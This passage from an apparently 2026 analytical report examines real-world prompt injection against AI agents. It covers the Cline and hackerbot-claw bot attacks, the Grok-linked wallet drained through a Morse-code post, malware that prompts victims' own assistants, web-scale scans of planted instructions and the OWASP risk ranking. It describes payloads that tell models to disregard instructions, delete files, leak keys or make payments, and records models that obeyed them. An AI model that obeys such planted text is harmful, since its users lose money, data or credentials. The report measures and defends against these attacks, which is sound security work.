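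The same family of models followed the injection aimed at Cline, at least in Khan's tests, and refused these four. The wording may explain the difference. The text in Cline's issue described installing a helper tool, an ordinary preparatory step for programmers. It closely resembles the case Willison put to Anthropic in August, in which malicious software comes with plausible instructions. The hackerbot-claw injections were instructions to disregard the model's rules or vandalise the project, which are much easier to recognise as an attack. Another possible explanation is that ambient-code was using a newer model than Cline. Four failures are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and at the usual 95% confidence limit they are compatible with a success rate as high as about one in two.

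Hamsen and colleagues didn't conclude from their own experience that such bots are safe. They cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Opus 4.6, the newest model they mention. They also report that more than 10,000 public GitHub workflows use the Claude component that Cline's bot was built on. That figure is an upper estimate of exposure, because a workflow resembles Cline's only if strangers can trigger it and it can do something dangerous. Nobody has published a count of workflows that meet both conditions.

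### The wallet controlled by Grok's posts

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on the social network X. Another company, Bankr, runs an agent on X that moves cryptocurrency when users post a request. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its agent, and had created one for Grok. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money. Grok used that account to reply to strangers, who therefore had considerable influence over what it posted.

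In May 2026 an attacker took advantage of this. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft. The wallet held a digital membership card for Bankr, which expanded what the wallet was allowed to transfer. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the card as a gift. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok apparently decoded it in public, and Bankr's agent treated the decoded text as an order from the wallet's owner. The agent sent out three billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB.

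This case passes all three tests. The attacker used a live system, took something of value and never had the wallet's private key, which normally authorises payments. His X account gave him no right to spend Grok's money, so he needed a model to turn his words into an order that seemed to come from Grok. Grok arguably did nothing unusual, since decoding a message is a normal request for a chatbot. The serious mistake was to treat a chatbot's public replies as payment instructions. Under Willison and Bista's rule, an agent handling a stranger's text would have had only the stranger's privileges, and the transfer would have failed.

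The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the amount taken at $150,000 to $200,000 in an AI-generated summary, and at $155,000 to $180,000 in its explanation of why the event counts as an incident. 0xDeployer said that about 80% of the funds had been returned and that the remaining 20% was in dispute, which leaves a lasting loss of perhaps $30,000 to $40,000. It is unclear who lost the money, because the wallet belonged to a chatbot's account and xAI wasn't managing it. The AI Incident Database names holders of DRB among the people allegedly harmed.

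The clearest theft by injection was modest, and its target was unusual, since few companies would connect a bank account to a chatbot that answers the public. But the same method can deliver a stranger's instructions to any agent that follows instructions in another model's output. The owner of the money has no chance to notice a suspicious message because he never receives one.

### Malware that prompts the victim's own assistant

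In July 2025 an attacker put a malicious prompt into Amazon Q, Amazon's programming assistant. He had obtained a credential with excessive permissions from the system that builds the assistant's editor extension, and he used it to add code to the official version, which Amazon then distributed to its customers. The code was meant to start the assistant with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error prevented the code from running and that the attack affected no customers.

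The Amazon Q case involved a real attacker but no known harm. Whether it counts as injection depends on how strictly one reads the definition. It does on a looser reading, since the assistant would have received the attacker's text and acted on it against its user's wishes. The stricter reading, which the injection test uses, excludes it because the attacker didn't need a model to be confused about who was speaking. His code was already part of a program that customers had installed, and a few ordinary lines could have deleted their files just as well.

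A month later, other attackers used the same idea against Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. They uploaded malicious versions to npm. Their code searched the victim's computer for AI programs, such as the Claude and Gemini command-line tools, and used them to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

This attack seems to be the basis of a much-simplified statistic. In the press release for its annual report, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that adversaries had exploited AI tools at more than 90 organisations by "injecting malicious prompts". The full report uses a similar number only in its account of Nx, where CrowdStrike says it responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. Both passages also mention commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike doesn't state the connection, but it is hard to see what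 else the 90 could refer to. A reader of the press release alone could easily think that AI assistants at 90 companies had obeyed instructions planted in an email.

If that is right, the statistic is good evidence of a large attack but weak evidence about prompt injection. The attackers got in through poisoned software, before any model was involved. Finding the code running on a customer's system also doesn't show that an AI tool was installed there, that the tool followed the attackers' instructions, or that anything was stolen. The press release's other prominent figure, an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", concerns criminals who use AI in their own work, so it isn't evidence about prompt injection.

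During the hackerbot-claw campaign, the attacker released a malicious editor extension that worked in a similar way. Pillar Security, which published Cohen's analysis, points out that the developer's own AI assistant did the stealing in response to a single prompt. This method may well appeal to criminals, because security software looks for known malicious programs and may not flag an installed assistant for reading files. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails wouldn't help much either, because the malicious program's prompt appears to come from the user. These attacks are a reason to limit what an assistant can do on a computer that might become infected, but they don't show how often injection gives outsiders their first access.

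### Binance and the hijacked AI tool

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) summarises Binance's initial report, published the following week. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

In June, a Binance engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned his role and the names of his colleagues. In September they approached a different engineer with a fake job offer. After two rounds of interviews, they persuaded him to download a coding assignment onto his work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software didn't recognise.

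On 20 October, the attackers used the infected computer and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of two more engineers' machines. On one of them they found a credential for deploying software to Binance's servers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and reached the service that authorises payments. They then gave their own program partial control over one of the exchange's wallets.

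Binance has not said that any of this involved prompt injection. Its report refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", but the report didn't specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it, according to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the figure is in Australian dollars). ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, but the passages it quotes from Binance don't describe one.

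At least three explanations fit the published facts. The attackers may have opened the tool from the infected computer and made requests as the employee. In that case the tool gave an employee too much access, and the attack needed no injection. They may have exploited an ordinary programming flaw, as other criminals did with Langflow. Or they may have used indirect prompt injection, planting text that their victims' assistants later read and followed as instructions. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reported that Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and the controls on access to them. That would be a sensible response to any of the three.

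It is equally hard to say how much of the loss depended on the tool. If it was the only way to reach the two engineers' computers, the whole theft depended on it. But the attackers already controlled a computer inside the company, knew whom to target and had malware that went undetected, and intruders moved from one machine to the next long before language models existed. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, listed the infected software, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions as parts of the attack that needed no language model. The share of the loss due to the AI tool could therefore be anything from none to all of it, and so could the share due to injection.

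This uncertainty matters because the theft was so large. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reported that Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves roughly $3.5 billion. If the investigation finds a prompt injection, the documented losses from the cases here will rise from under $200,000 to several billion dollars. Until then, counting Binance as a prompt-injection attack or ruling it out is a guess.

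### Ready-made tools for attackers

Most criminals don't invent their own methods. If they could buy or copy a working injection, the number of attempts could grow much faster than the number of people who understand language models. The Cline attacker seems to have copied nearly everything. He took his injection from Khan's tests, and traces in the nightly job suggest he used Khan's own tool for the cache. Khan notes that another security company, Aikido, had already published a description of the same weakness. All of this material was free and came from people trying to improve security.

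According to the account behind hackerbot-claw, the system searched for targets and tested them by itself, using an index of 47 vulnerability patterns grouped into nine classes. Its operator could add injection to the list with very little effort and keep trying it even if it rarely worked. That weakens the argument that injection isn't worth an attacker's effort, at least for public code repositories, where a program can find the targets and try each one.

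CrowdStrike's report has less evidence of a criminal trade in injection tools. The company counted how often users of internet forums, criminal and otherwise, mentioned different AI models throughout 2025. They mentioned ChatGPT most and models tuned for cybercrime, such as WormGPT, much less. Criminals use WormGPT to write malware or phishing messages, so mentions of it don't show demand for ways to hijack other people's assistants.

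CrowdStrike found criminals experimenting with injection. In one reported case, they hid text in a phishing email to confuse the AI system checking incoming mail, presumably so that the email would reach a person. This is a modest use of injection, because a human victim still has to fall for the message, but it fits easily into what phishing gangs already do. CrowdStrike judged that such techniques had not yet worked consistently at scale. Its observations end in December 2025, so they can't show whether a market has developed since.

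### The cases compared

| Case | Real attacker | Injection necessary | Harm | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Yes | No, the attacker could already run code | None known | None |
| Nx, August 2025 (probably CrowdStrike's "90 organisations") | Yes | No, the attackers could already run code | Likely, extent unclear | Unknown |
| Cline, January–February 2026 | Yes, perhaps a bounty hunter | Very probably | Yes, minor | Unwanted software, about 4,000 downloads |
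| hackerbot-claw, February–March 2026 | Yes | No, all four known attempts failed | Yes | Stolen credentials, deleted releases |
| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | $150,000–$200,000, about 80% returned |
| Binance, October 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | $6.34 billion, about $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted |

### What case reports cannot show

These six attacks are ones that became widely known, so the two successes among them don't give a success rate for injection. That would require the total number of attempts, which nobody has counted. Two successes in a hundred attempts would mean a very different risk to a typical operator than two in a hundred million. Failed attempts hardly ever become public. The four by hackerbot-claw did because the attacker was conspicuous, the projects were open and the victims kept good records.

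Successful attacks can stay hidden too. The person who published the altered Cline release drew attention by installing a well-known program on strangers' computers. Grok's wallet was on a public blockchain, where anyone could see the money leave. A thief who used an injection to copy a few files from a private mailbox would leave much less evidence. Even with Cline, Bargury found the injection only because a public archive had kept a copy of the deleted issue, and he couldn't recover the code it led to.

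Victims who discover an attack may say little about it or describe it in other terms. In its first advisory, Cline called the incident an unauthorised publication and rated its severity as low, so someone searching for reports of prompt injection could have missed it. Binance published a detailed account of the fake recruiters but left out how the AI tool worked. It may have good reasons, such as an unfinished investigation or a weakness that other companies share.

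Security companies have the opposite incentive, since an alarming new kind of attack helps to sell their products. CrowdStrike's press release, for example, presented its count of 90 organisations more dramatically than the technical report did. The published cases therefore probably miss some real injections and include some attacks that weren't injections, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

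## What scans of the public web have found

Researchers can search public web pages for planted prompt injections, though nobody can count every attempt. Between March and July 2026, Google, three security companies, and a team of independent and university researchers published the results of such searches. They found thousands of injections, many apparently meant to deter or annoy companies that copy web pages for AI. Very few were attempts to steal data or money, and none of the searchers could identify a real victim.

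### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most detailed count, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Running a detection model on that many pages would have taken too much computing power, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They took the phrases from published research and known attacks, then added variants with different verbs and nouns.

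A page can match a search phrase without containing an injection, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. They grouped matches with similar wording and placement, opened sample pages in a browser, and checked whether the text was addressed to a machine or only described an attack to human readers. They reviewed ungrouped matches one by one. The exception was matches in HTTP headers, the technical notes that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. The researchers counted all of these as injections, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be in a header.

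They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue computers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387. These extra finds can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched and so had no total to compare them with. Common Crawl does provide a total. The injections there were on 9,676 pages:

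9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million

They came from 285 hosts, about 11 in every million. An agent reading 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would find an injected page about once every four months.

An agent's exposure to injections depends on which pages it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injections on the 10,000 most popular sites and the highest concentration on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites would probably meet fewer of them. An attacker can make an encounter more likely by getting a page to the top of the search results for something agents look up.

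### Who planted the injections, and why

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that sites host for other people, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8% (220 injections on 127 pages) were in comments and forum posts, where any stranger can write. These are the closest match to the attacks in which researchers posted forged comments on a site the victim trusted.

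The researchers also judged each injection's purpose from its wording. They gave some injections several labels, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect writing or personal data | 4,093 | Don't use this page for training |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | Put a certain phrase in the job application |
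| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote something | 1,521 | Praise this product, cite this page, prefer this candidate |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Thirteen injections, fewer than one in a thousand, tried to steal data. Nine sought only the system prompt, and the other four sought secrets such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. The 13 injections were on ten pages. Even if all ten pages came from Common Crawl, an agent reading 1,000 random pages a day would take more than 300 years, on average, to reach one. A million such agents would together reach one about eight times a day, so a rare injection can still reach a susceptible agent.

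Another 157 injections, counted under disruption in the table, contained commands such as to delete files or wipe a database. An agent with the right access could do serious damage by obeying them.

Most of the disruption category is much milder, and some of it is hardly hostile. One injection, which Khodayari and colleagues classify as offensive, tells the model to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The blogger Bailey put almost the same sentence on his own site, and he explains why in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*. He had learned that OpenAI had used his writing without asking, and he didn't trust the usual notices telling bots to stay away. He hoped to make copying his posts expensive, though he wasn't sure it would work. His original version asked for 100,000 repetitions. The number had risen to five million by the time his blog appeared as one of 12 cases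 in *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Bailey used disruption to protect his content. Many of the other 8,894 probably had the same purpose, since Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the main targets were crawlers and scrapers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. The most common wording in their data, a demand for random numbers, also appears in notices that forbid AI companies to train on a site.

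The number of injections also overstates how many people are planting them. The researchers sorted the texts into 363 templates, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, about half of the 2,042 in the combined data. An unusual type of header appeared on almost exactly the same number of hosts, so a single company or piece of software may well have put the text on all of them. One site had the same injection on 548 of its pages.

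Many of the injections were old. For each page with an injection in October 2025, the researchers looked for an archived copy from a year before, and 66% of the copies they found already contained an injection. The other 34% of pages gained theirs within the year, but this isn't a growth rate, because the sample leaves out any page whose owner removed an injection before October 2025.

### Whether models obeyed the planted text

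Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether these injections work. They picked 100 with different wordings, each on a real page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four formats:

- plain text, with all formatting code removed
- HTML, the code that a browser turns into a page
- the server's raw response, including its headers
- a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it

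The researchers read every answer from the 5,200 runs to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of writing the summary, and whether it had pointed the injection out.

| Models | Runs | Obeyed | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 small open models | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| 5 medium open models | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| 3 large open models | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
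| 2 closed models | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

The models followed the injected instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6% of the total. The page's format mattered at least as much as the model's size. Across all models, injections succeeded in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML and on snapshots, and 0.2% on raw responses. The success rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text. The published rates for plain text imply that all five successes against closed models were also in that format, a rate of 2.5% for those models on plain text.

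The researchers attribute this to how most injections are hidden, for example in white letters on a white background. The HTML includes the code that hides the text, which gives the model evidence that the text is suspicious. Once a program strips out that code, the injection looks like any other sentence on the page. A developer may well strip it out anyway, because plain text is much shorter and therefore cheaper to process.

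In some runs, the model appeared to resist the injection only because it couldn't read the page. HTML and raw responses were often too long for a model to process, and about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error. In six other runs, the model recognised the injection but followed it anyway, for instance by warning the user about the page and then switching to German as instructed.

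About half of the injections in the study were in HTTP headers. These never reach the model in many assistants, which give it only the text or HTML of a page.

The 0.6% for closed models is encouraging, but it covers only two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. The task was also low-risk because the models had no tools. They could not send money or delete files even if an injection told them to, and the worst possible outcome was a bad summary. Khodayari and colleagues say that models could be more or less susceptible on other tasks. The injections were also fixed sentences, mostly crude ones, whereas the attackers who did much better in controlled tests revised theirs until they worked.

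Multiplying the two main results gives a rough estimate of the background risk. If eight pages in a million contain an injection and a closed model follows 0.6% of them, it will follow one on about one page in 20 million, and the only damage will usually be a spoiled summary. This estimate assumes that all injection wordings are equally common, which they aren't. It also covers only agents that come across an injection by accident, so it is of little use for judging the risk to an agent that someone has deliberately targeted.

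### Google's scan and the 32% rise

Google's team searched Common Crawl too, so the two studies partly overlap. The team looked for familiar injection phrases, then had Google's Gemini model judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People reviewed the results. In April 2026, Google published its findings with examples but without counts.

Most of the instructions found were harmless or self-serving. Some site owners played pranks. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one that told assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Other owners gave assistants useful context for their summaries, or told them to recommend the owner's business above its competitors. At least one of these promotional texts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Some owners wanted to keep AI away,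 and one tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

Google classed two kinds of injection as malicious. A small number aimed to steal data, for example by telling an assistant to collect passwords and email them to an address. The example Google showed was a site owner's experiment. Others told the assistant to delete everything on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google found no significant number of advanced attacks on the public web through February 2026, not even copies of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

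Google reported a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, which made headlines, but it didn't publish the counts behind the figure. The count could have risen from 25 to 33, which could easily be due to chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000, which would be a real increase beyond reasonable doubt and would mean there were a lot of malicious pages.

The increase could also have uninteresting causes. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots contain between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for their size. If February's snapshot was a third larger than November's, the count would rise by about a third even if malicious injections were no more common. One site owner copying an injection onto hundreds of pages could have a similar effect, depending on how Google counted.

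In the other study, Khodayari and colleagues found 170 injections that tried to steal data or run destructive commands. If Google started from a similar number, a 32% increase would be about 54 more, spread over billions of pages. At that pace, the total would triple in a year, but these injections would still take several years to become common. Google expected attacks to increase in both scale and sophistication.

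### What the security companies found

Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler looked for individual cases of prompt injection worth describing and did not estimate how common they are. All three sell products that are supposed to block pages containing such attacks, and they say so in their reports.

The most elaborate injection, first reported by Unit 42 in December 2025, was on a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. An AI system that checks advertisements should reject such a page, so the page included hidden text saying that a compliance team had already approved it. The message appeared in 24 places, hidden in different ways, so a filter that caught one copy might miss another. Some copies were in zero-size letters, some were in other languages, and some were assembled by a script after the page loaded.

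This was clearly a fraudster who had put in some work. Unit 42 headed its account "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass", but it also wrote that it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in actual use.

Unit 42's other cases include attempts to make an agent buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid service, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. It rated the severity of each one by its author's intent, because it had little information about which injections work. A line telling any AI that reads it to delete its database therefore counts as "critical", however unlikely a model is to obey. Unit 42 reports that 14.2% of the injections in its data aimed to destroy data, compared with about 1% for Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42 doesn't say how many injections it counted or how it found the pages, so readers can't tell whether it saw a more dangerous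 part of the web or just a small and unusual sample.

In April, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, described ten more sites. The payloads include attempts to steal an API key, delete a directory, open a site's administration page and collect donations, and the same $5,000 PayPal request that Unit 42 had reported. Several of the others look like jokes. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to scatter the word "cows" through the summary, and a third sits in code labeled "AI funnies". The attempt to steal an API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise, so that page may be a puzzle.

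Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he doesn't name any AI system that carried one out. On a marketing page, Forcepoint goes further and calls the ten finds "working attacks", though it has shown only that the text was on the web pages.

He also argues that the same wording on several sites suggests organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted that neither Forcepoint nor Google had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Ordinary copying would explain the repetition just as well. Bailey published his cabbage sentence publicly, and other site owners responded with their own methods.

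Zscaler came closest to finding a working theft. Its July report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes a website with fake documentation for a Python library. The site's author had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error message would find it. Hidden text then told the agent that the error came from a missing licence key, which it could buy for $3 by card or about the same in cryptocurrency. Human visitors saw the same offer. Zscaler linked the author to ten GitHub repositories that pointed to similar sites. One of those sites was the running-shoe site from Unit 42's report, so the two companies were partly describing the same person's work.

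Zscaler tested the trick on 26 models, using an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit in a sealed test environment. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15% of the models, far above the 0.6% of runs in which closed models obeyed Khodayari and colleagues' injections. A share of models isn't directly comparable to a share of runs, but the page was also much more likely to fool an agent, because the agent was trying to fix a programming problem and had the means to pay, and the site presented the purchase as a normal part of the repair. The injection in Cline's bug report relied on the same kind of plausibility.

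SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but never the amount the site asked for. This is decent evidence that no agent had paid in cryptocurrency, but it doesn't cover the card payments, which leave no public record. If a $3 payment turned up, it might have come from a human programmer who fell for the same page.

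Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. At that price, the attacker would need many victims to make much money, since a thousand successful payments would bring in only about $3,000.

Zscaler's other find was a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden text telling models that it was the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake as official when they could compare it with the real site. Without the real site for comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. These results came from the company's own sandboxed tests, as Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*,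 although Zscaler described them as "measurable real-world impact".

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, overstates Zscaler's findings. According to its AI-generated summary, the two campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler reported none. The only agents Zscaler saw make payments were its own, and they had no real money to spend.

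### What the scans could not see

Public web pages are the easiest place to look for injections, but attackers probably have better places to plant them. A criminal could send injections to thousands of companies by email, the method used in EchoLeak, and these scans would not count any of them. The scans also miss private documents and anything else behind a password.

Social media is another large gap, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or opt out of crawling. Google wrote in April that people had seen injections on social media and that it would cover them in a separate study, which it doesn't appear to have released. Keane's *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* examined 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 whose members are mostly AI agents. Models are certain to read an injection posted there, which makes Moltbook worth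 studying but a poor guide to LinkedIn or Facebook.

A website whose server recognises AI agents can also send them an injection while sending everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed such injections. A scan of saved pages can also miss text that a script assembles after the page has loaded, as on the page selling military glasses.

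The most important limitation of these scans is that they search for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they confirmed were attempts to replace the model's task outright, but they searched for phrases commonly used to do that, so they were almost certain to get this result. Google's conclusion that attackers were unsophisticated has the same problem, because careful attackers avoid well-known phrases that filters also look for. Such a scan would probably have missed EchoLeak's email and the forged comments that fooled coding agents, along with injections in images and most of those in languages other than English.

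The counts are therefore a minimum. They are fairly good evidence that crude injections with serious aims were rare on the open web in late 2025, but much weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who have reasons to hide and better places to put their text. The counts are also getting old. Agents that can spend money and run programs have become more common since Common Crawl saved those pages, which gives attackers more reason to try. Khodayari and colleagues have published their scripts and the text of the injections, and collecting the data took about four weeks, so another team could repeat the count on a newer snapshot to see whether attackers have responded.

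## Why experts and incident records rank the risk differently

Few of the injections found on the open web were dangerous, and few published attacks clearly depended on one. Yet security practitioners have ranked prompt injection as the top risk for three years running. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, published in early August, is the first edition to compare practitioners' rankings with a large set of incident records. Prompt injection came first in the practitioners' vote and 12th in the incident data, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). RockCyber is the consultancy of Rock Lambros, whom Cyber Security News names as one of the OWASP list's two project leads.

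### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions were based entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 records from public databases of software flaws and from a database of harm involving AI. Steve Wilson, the other project lead, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%.

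The project leads gave the vote more weight because they didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of people who do the work, Help Net Security reported. They considered a quarter enough to move a risk by a tier where the vote and the data differed sharply. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), published by a company that sells security testing, describes how the two compared for several of the ten risks:

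| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Vote and incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the data |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Full agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement on a higher place |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the data |

The 75% weight doesn't by itself explain why injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's two places. Injection would have scored:

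0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

If sensitive information disclosure came second in both the vote and the data, it would have scored 2.0 and taken first place. Even if it ranked much lower in the data, it would have overtaken injection as long as it placed above ninth. So OWASP probably combined the two in some other way. It may have used scores, which preserve the size of the gap between risks. For example, if injection got 95 points out of 100 in the vote and 10 in the data, while disclosure got 65 and 70, injection would win by about 74 to 66. Or the project leads may have limited how far the data could move any one risk.

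Invicti says injection kept the top place mainly because of the "defence effect", OWASP's explanation that few incidents reach public databases because teams work hard to block the attack. If the leads relied on that explanation when they settled the order, injection's first place rests partly on a theory about the data, and the ranking is not independent evidence for that theory.

### Who voted, and what they were judging

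Accounts of the vote differ greatly about its size. Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs all refer to hundreds of practitioners, but Lambros writes that the expert side was a survey of roughly 29. OWASP's own statements are vaguer. On its page for the list, OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing it, and a September announcement by OWASP (2026) mentions contributions from hundreds. A contributor might have drafted an entry or commented on one without ranking anything. Most likely, hundreds of people helped with the list and about 29 answered the survey that ranked the risks. Lambros co-led the project and had no obvious reason to understate the sample size.

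With 29 voters, the result is imprecise. If 60% of them put injection first, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. That margin assumes a random sample, but people who volunteer for a project on language-model security are probably more worried about it than most. The small sample matters more for the lower places, where two or three votes could change the order. It matters less for first place, which injection also held in earlier editions.

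Experts who commented on the new list mostly gave reasons that have little to do with how often attacks happen. Jason Soroko, of the security company Sectigo, told ReversingLabs that injection remains first because the flaw is architectural, so every countermeasure makes an attack less likely but cannot rule it out. Pete Pickerill, of the database-software company Liquibase, stressed the consequences, saying that a manipulated chatbot may embarrass its owner but a manipulated agent can take harmful action. At a conference in June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP called injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

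Of the factors that determine expected damage, experts' rankings mainly reflect how many systems are exposed, whether an attack can succeed and how bad the result could be. They hardly reflect how often attacks are attempted. An expert could therefore rank prompt injection first and still agree that criminals rarely use it.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now considers it as unavoidable as death and taxes, and says that attackers are improving their methods faster than models are learning to detect them. Published tests don't fit that claim about attackers well. Anthropic's newer models have resisted injection far better than their predecessors, although stronger automated attackers can undo part of that progress. Wilson may be right about companies that still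 use older models.

Many of these experts also have a financial interest in AI security. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, and the sponsors OWASP announced in September include several security vendors. This interest is a reason to be careful when they argue that AI security in general needs more money, but it doesn't explain why they rank injection above the other nine risks, since vendors sell protection against those too.

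### What OWASP counted as an incident

According to Lambros, the incident data came from four sources. Three are databases of software flaws: the CVE catalogue, GitHub's security advisories, and OSV, which covers open-source software. The fourth, AIAAIC, collects incidents and controversies involving AI and automation.

A flaw database lists a flaw when somebody finds and reports it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, has a CVE entry although it has no known victims. Money was stolen from Grok's wallet, but the theft involved two companies' products working together as designed, so it is much more likely to appear in a database of harm than in a flaw database. OWASP calls its data real-world incidents, but many of the records presumably describe weaknesses that nobody exploited. Its count therefore measures neither attacks nor losses, and a risk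 can rank high simply because developers find and publish many flaws of that kind.

The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* defines "incident" broadly. It has 7,725 entries, close to OWASP's total, and draws on some of the same databases, though it may be an unrelated collection. According to its documentation, an entry can be an actual attack, a disclosed flaw, a researcher's demonstration or the result of a security test. The dataset also has an entry for each probe in garak, a program that scans models for weaknesses, so some "incidents" are just kinds of attack that the program can simulate. Its labels show each entry's category and how carefully it was vetted, so users can filter out such entries. Quoting only the total makes AI attacks sound far more common than the data can support.

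Injection ranks much higher under other counting rules. Adversa AI, which sells AI security, attributed 35% of real-world AI security incidents in its 2025 report to "simple prompts". That term could include jailbreaks and direct injections as well as text hidden in a web page, and the company benefits if customers fear prompts. But a cause of more than a third of incidents would hardly rank 12th if OWASP had defined and counted incidents the same way.

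OWASP's own publications can also give different impressions. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's June report on agents described injection as the technique that ties most agent incidents together. The report linked injection to six of the ten categories in OWASP's separate list of risks for agents. That is good evidence that injection can contribute to many kinds of failure, but it doesn't show how often injection happened.

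The division between the two lists may also have lowered injection's count. The list for language-model applications covers models that serve as a component of an application. The project leads assign the risk to the agents' list once a model can call tools, remember things between sessions and trigger further events. If the classifiers followed the same division, they may have counted some of the most serious injections under excessive agency or left them out.

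### How closely the two rankings agree

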